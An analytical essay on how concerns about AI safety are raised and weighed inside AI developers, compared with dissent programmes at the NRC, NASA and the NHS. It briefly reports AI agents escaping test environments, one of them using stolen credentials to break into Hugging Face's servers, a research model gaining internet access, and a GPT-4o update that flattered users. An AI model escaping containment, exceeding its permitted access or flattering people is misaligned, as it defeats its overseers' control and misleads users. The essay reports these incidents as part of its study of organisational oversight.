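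Red team members should run the required tests the same way every time, but somebody has to question that routine to decide whether the tests are sufficient. Psychological safety can also make it easier to suggest misconduct. Frazier and colleagues cite earlier research in which psychologically safe teams were more likely to cheat if their members judged actions mainly by their results. In a team like that, the person who feels free to speak up may be the one who proposes skipping a test and recording it as passed.

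## What happens after a concern is raised

Suppose the tester tells the launch manager that three days of red-teaming are too few. He probably set that schedule or agreed to it, so he has to judge a warning that also criticizes his own work. Studies of managers suggest that many would take it badly. The public record of AI developers is harder to interpret. Several warnings reached people with authority but did not change the decision, and a few decisions did change, possibly because of staff.

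### How managers judge people who challenge them

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes *challenging* voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from *supportive* voice, which defends it. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, the first of the paper's three studies collected data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, and found that people who challenged more received lower performance ratings, while people who were supportive received higher ones.

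The restaurant data could just mean that weak performers complain more. In the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who had either challenged or supported existing practice. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates managed supplies for an imaginary bookstore chain, and members who challenged got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions. The experiments were small and the participants had nothing at stake, but the results agree with the restaurant data.

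The lower rating matters because OpenAI's ban on retaliation does not cover honest feedback. A manager who reacted like the participants in these studies would sincerely believe that the tester had become less loyal and less competent, so his poor review of her would be honest. An investigator would find no false statement in it, even though she received it because she objected.

An employee who raises a concern might also lose influence. NC State (2025) describes two studies in which leaders were less likely to empower employees who challenged them than employees who supported them. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to different descriptions of an employee, so the descriptions caused the difference. If a red-teamer's manager stops asking her to run tests, a compliance team would not recognise this as a penalty, but she will know less about the next model.

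Other research has found that managers rate people who speak up *more* highly. The findings may differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Burris's second study compared an objector with a supporter, but the tester's realistic alternative to objecting is to say nothing, and managers may not think much of people who never contribute either. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* suggests that the findings may also differ because managers and employees often disagree about how much an employee has spoken up. Employees who thought they spoke up more than their managers gave them credit for tended to fare worse. The tester may believe she gave a clear warning while her manager remembers a passing remark about the schedule.

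A good relationship with their leader may not help employees much when they have a concern. Contrary to their expectations, researchers at Notre Dame did not find that employees who felt close to their leaders raised more concerns about risk, or that leaders were more receptive to concerns from those employees.

*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) surveyed managers and their staff at a multinational oil and gas company. Managers who doubted their own ability to do the job asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, participants who were made to feel less competent as managers were more averse to an employee's input, apparently because it threatened their ego. If that carries over to AI developers, a launch manager who is out of his depth on red-teaming would be the least likely to ask the tester for her opinion, although he needs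 it more than a specialist would.

### Speaking to a boss and speaking to a colleague

A manager who dislikes hearing a concern can still do something about it. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, tested how much this matters at 93 branches of nine North American credit unions (customer-owned banks). They asked 801 employees and managers to name everyone they spoke up to with ideas or proposals. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance.

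The table shows the difference in rating between an average branch and one that was a standard deviation higher on each measure, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as branch size and the manager's past performance. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97, so a difference of 0.42 is a bit less than half a standard deviation.

| Who speaks up to whom | One standard deviation | Difference in rating |
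|---|---|---|
| Branch staff to their own manager | 2.1 more people | +0.42 |
| Staff of other branches to this manager | 2.8 more people | +0.34 |
| Branch staff to each other | 15 percentage points more of the possible pairs | −0.24 |
| Branch staff to one or two central colleagues | 0.19 on a measure of concentration | −0.29 |
| Branch staff to managers of other branches | 1.1 more people | −0.03 (no clear effect) |

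Talking to colleagues had weak results, which one of the tellers explained by saying that she needed someone to sound off to and had no intention of changing the procedure. Members of a red team do much the same when they agree over lunch that three days is absurd. Another employee had first checked with a coworker that the issue was worth taking to the boss, which is sensible if someone then raises it with the boss.

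I wouldn't lean heavily on the negative numbers.

Before any adjustments, the correlation between colleagues speaking up to each other and the branch's rating was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with 93 branches. The benefit of speaking to the manager also shrank by about a quarter once the researchers controlled for friendships and who asked whom for advice. The ideas were about attracting business and pleasing customers. A strong manager may also attract both good ratings and people with ideas. The study still supports the modest claim that it matters whether a concern reaches someone who can act, and that the total amount of talk is a poor guide to the outcome.

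### Warnings that reached someone and lost

The best-documented example at an AI developer comes from OpenAI's own account of a ChatGPT update. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. It later described this as the wrong call.

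The first three steps of the chain worked here. Testers noticed a problem, told the company and reached the decision-makers in time. The failure came when the decision-makers weighed the concern, because they treated good results on other measures as an answer to it. OpenAI had no automated test for flattery, so the testers' impression was its only evidence about the actual problem. The user trial could hardly have detected it, because people tend to like being flattered.

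OpenAI said afterwards that it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. This is a change in procedure, and the company volunteered that its own staff or contractors had been right. But its account is one-sided and leaves out how many testers objected, how strongly, and whether anyone explained the decision to them.

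A second case at OpenAI is closer to a disagreement about policy. In June 2025 the company's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. According to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged their leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but the leaders decided not to contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

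OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the shooting. It then loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new ones.

In hindsight, the employees who wanted to call the police were right, but it is hard to tell from this case whether the leaders weighed their view fairly. Many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and reporting them all would send police to the homes of many harmless users. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to see the other accounts that OpenAI's staff debated and know what those users went on to do. The concern reached people with authority months before the shooting, so neither fear of speaking up nor the lack of a channel explains what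 happened.

The tester's complaint has a close precedent. AIWI lists an April 2025 case in which anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They said testers had once found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month evaluation, and that the company had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both could be true, because automation saves time on tests a company already knows how to run, and those tests presumably didn't cover the capabilities that took two months to find. The public accounts don't reveal whether the insiders had complained to a manager first.

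### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, would produce violent and sexualised pictures. The tool ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. He wrote to US senators in January 2024. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator.

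Within days of Jones's March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. He had also asked the company to take the product off the market, which it never did. Microsoft said it had proper internal channels and had recommended that he use them so it could test his claims. OpenAI said it had looked into his report and that his technique did not get around its safety systems.

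Part of the difficulty was that it was unclear who should handle Jones's concern. Microsoft could change the product and OpenAI could change the model, so each had some reason to think the other should deal with it. An employee of a company that builds on someone else's model may therefore have a working hotline but no way to reach anyone who can fix the problem. The timing of the blocked prompts suggests that the publicity mattered more than three months of internal reports, though Microsoft may already have been working on the problem.

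### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

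A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety.

Each gave a different account of the reasons:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. As Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported, he replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
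- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can check what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out. He said that he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

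The letter's signatories also deny that any of them leaked information for an article in The Information about less monitorable model designs. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at the company ever raised with them.

OpenAI disputes all this. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. After the letter appeared, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the details.

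Outsiders can't settle this from public information. A company is entitled to fire people who share its secrets, and it often has legal and privacy reasons for not explaining itself. The researchers have an obvious interest in their version being believed. Both accounts could be partly true, because all three might have broken a rule that OpenAI had rarely enforced. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with outside partners for commercial reasons. If they kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

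The case is also an imperfect test of OpenAI's internal channels, since none of the three describes being dismissed over a report to Compliance or the Integrity Line. The letter contains some of the best evidence that speaking up at OpenAI used to work. Its writers, who had reason to be bitter, said that until the previous week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and were encouraged to consult independent safety organisations.

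Whoever is right about the dismissals, former colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Wang says she reported her mistake immediately and then heard it given as the reason for her dismissal. If her colleagues believe that, some of them will keep quiet about their own errors. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and doing so would help even if the company was right to dismiss them.

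They also asked OpenAI to keep its September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor.

### Two resignations and a petition

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the same time after three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of his essay in The Atlantic. Robinson argued that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, and wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe.

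Explaining why he left, Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". This explanation fits neither fear nor futility very well. On this account, the concern about culture mostly never became a proposal that anyone could accept or reject, so a hotline would have been little use to him. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

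Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew far more attention. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was resigning because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent systems. A day later, his post had more than 115 million views. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have vested in another two. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

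It is unclear whether Coxon had raised his concerns internally. The Axios interview mentions no complaint to a manager and no use of Anthropic's reporting line. He did say that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to later. His objection was to the race among AI developers, which a compliance officer cannot stop. Anthropic's published channel takes reports that the company has breached its safety framework, so he apparently had nothing to report there.

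*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The fact that a senior employee could publicly agree with a departing critic is some evidence against a climate of fear at Anthropic. His reply also suggests that the obstacle was not ignorance, since the people responsible for the problem already knew about it.

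After his warning, Coxon agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties the city recovers from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Collective action inside OpenAI has been less visible. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" in this sense. Some of the 394 may also have signed the industry-wide letter in July.

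By November the leaders were using similar language. Sam Altman described his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written an essay on pacing. Staff may have helped persuade them, but the summer's incidents may have too, and it is easier for a company to adopt this language than to delay a launch.

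Many staff remained worried. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Researchers feared that executives would put profits before safety, and employees at several companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

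These debates were a form of voice because they took place inside the companies, and the reporting shows that many people were willing to disagree. The reporting can't show how common the view was, because two dozen sources are a small share of two companies with thousands of staff, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter.

### Decisions that did change

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for good results. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. These are much larger concessions to safety than the extra week the tester wants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) links the second pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

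That means an incident triggered the pause, and OpenAI hasn't credited an objection from staff. But someone or something had to notice the model's access and report it to a person who could stop the training. If an engineer did, the pause is a clear example of a channel working, but if it was an automated alarm, the pause is little evidence of whether staff are heard. The July letter and the petition could also have made executives more willing to pause, and there isn't enough public information to distinguish these explanations.

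Both companies had also paused some evaluations earlier in the summer, after disclosing that their models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. The company again didn't say who had asked for the delay.

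The same information is missing for earlier delays. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released it in August. Someone usually has to ask for more testing time, so staff probably argued for the delay, but OpenAI announced it as a company decision.

In its own compliance review, Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay in 2024 that breached its safety framework, but the review doesn't show whether an employee had reported the delay first.

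A company sometimes does what an objector wanted but gives another reason. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed a planned adult-content feature for ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. In March the company postponed the feature, saying that it had higher priorities, so it is unclear whether to count this as a decision changed by an internal objection.

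The clearest case in which staff changed a decision dates from 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. The internal letter soon reached the press, so even here it is hard to tell how much the internal objection would have achieved alone.

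### Why the known cases can't give a failure rate

Almost every case in this section is known because something went wrong or somebody left. If a tester raises a concern and the launch manager gives her another week and fixes the weakness she finds, journalists are unlikely to hear about it, because neither she nor the company has much reason to publicise it and a confidentiality agreement may forbid her to.

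Invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose that a fifth of badly handled concerns become public and that well-handled ones never do.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised in a year | 200 | 20 |
| Handled badly | 10 | 10 |
| Badly handled and public | 2 | 2 |
| Share handled badly | 5% | 50% |

Newspapers would report two scandals at each company, although Company A handles concerns ten times as well as the other. Company A might look worse, because a workplace where people speak up freely probably has more staff willing to talk to reporters. Newspapers would report no scandals at a third company where everyone was too frightened to raise concerns.

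The public record can also make internal channels look more effective than they are. Companies choose which delays to announce, and a spokesperson responding to a critical story has good reason to mention a launch the company held back. Some of the worst failures never become public, because the employee gave up or the danger never led to harm.

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, consisting of 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed in each case. Selection shapes these results, because someone for whom the internal channel had worked would have had no reason to go outside, and a case in which nothing changed would be less likely to become famous.

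The six are also a varied group. They include Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research on the harm its products caused, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and still can't find work. Neither was warning about a large AI model. Jones's situation is the closest to the tester's.

All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists, and AIWI concludes that in each one the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five, which could reflect worse conduct, more leaks or more reporters assigned to those companies. One xAI case describes an internal failure fairly directly. The company's own safety team had raised concerns about exposure to child sexual abuse material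 and, according to AIWI, nobody acted on them.

One well-documented case, however it came to light, can still show that a particular kind of failure happens. The GPT-4o update shows that testers can bring a valid concern to decision-makers in time but be overruled because of a metric that didn't measure the problem. Estimating how often this happens would require a dated record of every concern, and no AI developer has published one.

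## Speak-up programmes evaluated in other industries

No AI developer has published what happened to the concerns its staff raised, but some organisations in other industries have published part of this information about their own staff's concerns. The US nuclear regulator has the longest record, from its procedure for staff who think one of its decisions is wrong. NASA has a similar procedure for launch decisions. England's National Health Service (NHS) appoints people to help staff raise concerns, and Boeing runs a company-wide reporting system. The evaluations contain a lot of information about what staff think of these programmes and how often they use them, but much less about whether the programmes changed decisions.

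### Written dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Its staff can formally object to a technical decision without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, as the tester wants to do. They use the *non-concurrence process* while the decision is still a draft and file a *differing professional opinion* (DPO) once the agency has adopted it.

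Under the directive that governs DPOs, NRC (2023), an employee should first talk to the managers concerned. If that fails, she fills in a form that sets out the agency's position, why she disagrees, how much the issue matters for safety and what she would do instead. She can also suggest people for the panel that reviews her case. She can't file anonymously, but a manager may agree to file for her and try to keep her name private.

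The programme's manager screens the form and may bring the employee who filed it together with the decision-maker to look for a quick solution. If they don't find one, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list she provides. Her supervisor and her supervisor's boss can't chair it, and the agency tries to exclude anyone who helped make the decision. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her before it starts, which makes it harder to answer a weaker objection than the one she made. It should ignore her motives and qualifications.

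The panel only advises. The head of the office that took the original position normally makes the decision and must explain it in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Leaving the decision to that person is the weakest point of the design, because they have a reason to defend the office's work. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

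The directive set these targets:

| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the form | 10 |
| Look for a quick solution | 10 |
| Set up the panel | 10 |
| Panel writes its report | 75 |
| Office head decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

That is 27 weeks, and an appeal could add another 77 business days. Some approvals expire sooner. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), by an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde power plant. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had exploded in a test, and the plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for only 10 days without a replacement. The NRC approved the owner's requests for 21 days and then 62, and staff filed DPOs against the approval. On the 2023 timetable, the reactor could have used up all 62 days long before the NRC had to answer the DPOs.

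A non-concurrence would suit the tester better because she is objecting before the launch. But non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days. As of 2018, a manager with a "compelling reason" could also sign the disputed document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection.

### What the NRC learned about its own programme

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely file differing professional opinions (DPOs). NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years, which led to 24 decisions. The agency surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight called the review panel knowledgeable, independent and impartial, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. The agency's public summary didn't mention how often it had changed its position in response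 to a DPO.

Another survey the same year had much worse results. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of the participants, apparently staff who had filed non-concurrences, reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The difference may come from who answered each survey. Non-concurrences also interrupt a colleague's unfinished work, which probably causes more friction than questioning a settled position.

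The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of management, checked some of these claims against personnel records in 2010. In several cases, the employee's score had dropped in the rating period right after the objection, but the auditors could not establish that the objection had caused the drop. An outside reviewer of the tester's file would face the same difficulty.

An earlier audit, in 2000, found late and unresolved cases. Only one of seven offices had met its milestones, and many staff believed filing would hurt their careers, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

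The most detailed evaluation is an internal study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). It examined reprisal and the "chilling effect", the perception that management suppresses, discourages or punishes concerns. In a 1994 survey, some staff called filing an objection "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, and the share who believed people could take the truth up the chain of command without reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Neither share changed significantly between 2009 and 2015.

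The study can't show that the DPO programme caused these gains, because the agency changed much else over the same years and there was no comparison group. It also reports that in 2015, 20% of staff had heard of someone who had suffered a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. About 15% would not use the formal procedures, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

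Formal complaints suggested a much smaller problem, as only about five reports of reprisal appeared to have reached the agency in three years. But the agency had no central record, and a complaint that passed through several offices could be counted more than once. The study suggested that employees might stay quiet because they expected disbelief, inaction or further retaliation. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a company's workplace is safe.

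The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blacked out the survey results for people who had filed objections, saying the groups were so small that individuals could be identified. Someone leaked the page to Lochbaum, who inferred in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that nine people who had filed differing professional opinions answered in 2013. Everyone in that group who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but he inferred that this was possibly only one person.

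Lochbaum argued that the NRC met its own definition of a chilled work environment, yet had intervened at power plants where smaller shares of staff were afraid. The complaint about double standards is fair, but the definition is very broad. It requires only that several people perceive a risk of reprisal, so few large employers would fall outside it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* reviewed surveys in which about 10% of staff thought the DPO programme wasn't working properly, while nearly a fifth expected it to harm the career of anyone who used it. Most were unsure whether it worked. Doubts about effectiveness usually outweigh fear, but the order may be reversed here because few employees had seen a DPO handled, while rumours about what happened to dissenters spread easily.

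*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the programme from interviews, surveys and written comments. Staff who had filed objections mostly doubted that the process was effective, while the managers who decided on the objections mostly found it slow and expensive. Harrison concluded that a main reason people might not file was that they thought the process was ineffective.

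The managers Harrison interviewed broadly agreed that the agency should keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to get an answer. That is a reasonable argument for a right to be heard, but it does little to show that the procedures improve safety. If ten years of objections changed nothing, either the agency was right every time or it wasn't weighing objections on their merits. Harrison also rejected the number of filings as a measure of success, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

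The evaluations slowly led to some changes. After a 2014 assessment, the NRC planned to set up a process for handling retaliation claims by June 2015. Its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* still listed a version of this process as unfinished in 2019, although the agency had accepted seven of the study's nine recommendations. The 2023 directive refers to a policy on retaliation claims, so the agency had adopted one by then.

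### The faster version of 2026

It is unclear whether the NRC can speed up the programme without weakening it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to make an objection's effect on schedules proportionate to its importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, urged faster decisions and more ways to settle disagreements before they escalate.

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and for handling a non-concurrence to between 11 and 15. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now work on a case full time instead of fitting it around their normal duties. The agency also no longer reviews issues it has already addressed, and a new screening tool ranks objections by importance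 for safety.

Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they don't show that a panel can investigate a complicated DPO within 21 business days. Mike King, the agency's top staff official, said many of these disputes were "not all that safety significant" and promised that reviews would stay thorough.

Some of the saved time was probably waste, because a review doesn't become more thorough while the case waits for someone to finish other work. The screening tool is riskier because the two sides often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety, and a low initial score can decide that dispute before anyone has studied it. If the tester's company screened her concern this way, the result would depend on whether the person scoring it already thought three days were enough.

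People outside the agency have also found a use for the written record. In September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, asked it for every non-concurrence and DPO about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, along with management's responses. The request covers 27 planned rules (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Even an objection that the agency rejected can therefore inform people who have power over the agency.

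In a paper on reactor inspections, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the commissioners that a colleague had objected to a proposed way of screening inspection findings. The commissioners approved the staff's inspection and screening changes in March 2026 despite the objection (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

### Dissent before a NASA launch

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Mission managers turned the idea down. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email arguing strongly for the images but never sent it. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam.

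NASA then gave engineers, safety staff and medical staff a *technical authority* separate from the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule. Under its project rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can come to agree with it, support it despite disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present these together to the next level of management in both chains. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator, and the decision goes on record.

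Requiring a joint document matters because it stops a manager from summarising an engineer's objection in her absence. The second option is also useful because it lets people register disagreement without fighting over every decision.

In 2006, for example, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve a shuttle launch because foam might still come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted a risk to the shuttle but argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if it was damaged. The two officials didn't appeal, partly for the same reason. The flight returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The people with the strongest objections had stated them to the person who decided, and he had given a reason for his decision.

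NASA has published little about how well the procedure usually performs. In 2018, Harrison compared the NRC's programme with others and noted that NASA offered anonymity and an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle disputes, but measured performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys. The main evidence therefore comes from individual missions, and the hardest recent case is Starliner.

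Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home, but NASA engineers doubted that they understood the problem well enough. In August, NASA decided to return the capsule empty and bring the astronauts back on a SpaceX spacecraft, even though this embarrassed a major contractor and kept the crew in space for months. Boeing had to show that the capsule was safe and couldn't, whereas during the Columbia shuttle's last flight managers had in effect asked engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous.

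The investigation was nevertheless critical. NASA's 311-page report (Central Florida Public Media, 2026), released in February 2026, classed the flight as a "type A" mishap, the highest category, which also covers Columbia and Challenger (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware, and could create "a culture incompatible with human spaceflight" if left uncorrected (Aerospace America). He also said that arguments over how to bring the crew home had turned unprofessional.

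An organisation can therefore reach a cautious decision in a way that makes people less willing to object next time. Someone who saw colleagues attacked in a meeting learns that disagreeing can get them attacked too, whichever side won. The formal procedure can require managers to hear a dissent, but it does little to control how they behave while hearing it.

Michael Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with Amy Edmondson, wrote in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) that many of the same difficulties seemed to have led to Starliner's problems. In their Columbia research, these included technical experts struggling to express dissent and share bad news. His comparison is plausible, but one important difference is that the doubts about Starliner in 2024 reached the decision-makers and prevailed.

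Boeing says it has since made significant cultural changes. The company has no date for Starliner's next flight, which will carry cargo, according to WKMG (2026). NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that NASA's safety advisory panel was due to brief Congress. No comparable outside oversight exists for launches at AI developers.

### Guardians in England's health service

England's NHS appoints people to help staff raise concerns, rather than panels to decide on them. In 2015, Sir Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the inquiry into hundreds of cases of poor care at a hospital in Stafford, reviewed how the NHS treated whistleblowers. On his recommendation, every NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) has had to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian since 2016.

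A nurse can take a concern to the guardian if she has already tried her manager or doesn't want to. The guardian listens, agrees with her on what to do, takes the matter to someone who can act on it and tells her the result. Afterwards the guardian asks whether she would speak up again. Guardians don't usually investigate concerns themselves. They report to their trust's board and have sent anonymised figures to the National Guardian's Office, which trained them and published the totals.

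Cases rose from about 7,000 in the year to March 2018 to more than 32,000 in the year to March 2024. About a fifth of the latest cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, and about twice as many involved inappropriate behaviour by colleagues. Around 80% of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again, though people with the worst experiences may not have replied.

In the NHS's annual staff survey for 2024, about 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. For concerns about unsafe clinical practice, the figures were about 72% and 57%. Many staff who feel safe to speak up are therefore not confident that their organisation will address their concerns.

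The share who felt safe fell from about 66% in 2020 while guardians handled a growing number of cases. The pandemic, staff shortages and strikes probably contributed, and guardians may have prevented a larger fall. The rise in cases may also reflect better recording and more guardians outside hospitals. But if more reports alone made a workforce more confident, the survey should have shown some increase.

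Aled Jones, Jill Maben and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians and examined six trusts in depth. They found that trusts had put the programme into practice in very different ways. Some guardians had a full-time post, but others fitted the role around another job with little or no protected time. Those with too little time could respond to individual cases but could rarely look for patterns across them or visit departments that never contacted them. Guardians also handled many personal conflicts, which left less time for warnings about patients.

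The study is good evidence about how the programme worked, but it can't show how much difference guardians made. Every trust had to appoint one at about the same time, so there were no similar trusts without guardians for comparison. If the government had introduced the role gradually, in random order, researchers could have compared the early trusts with the late ones.

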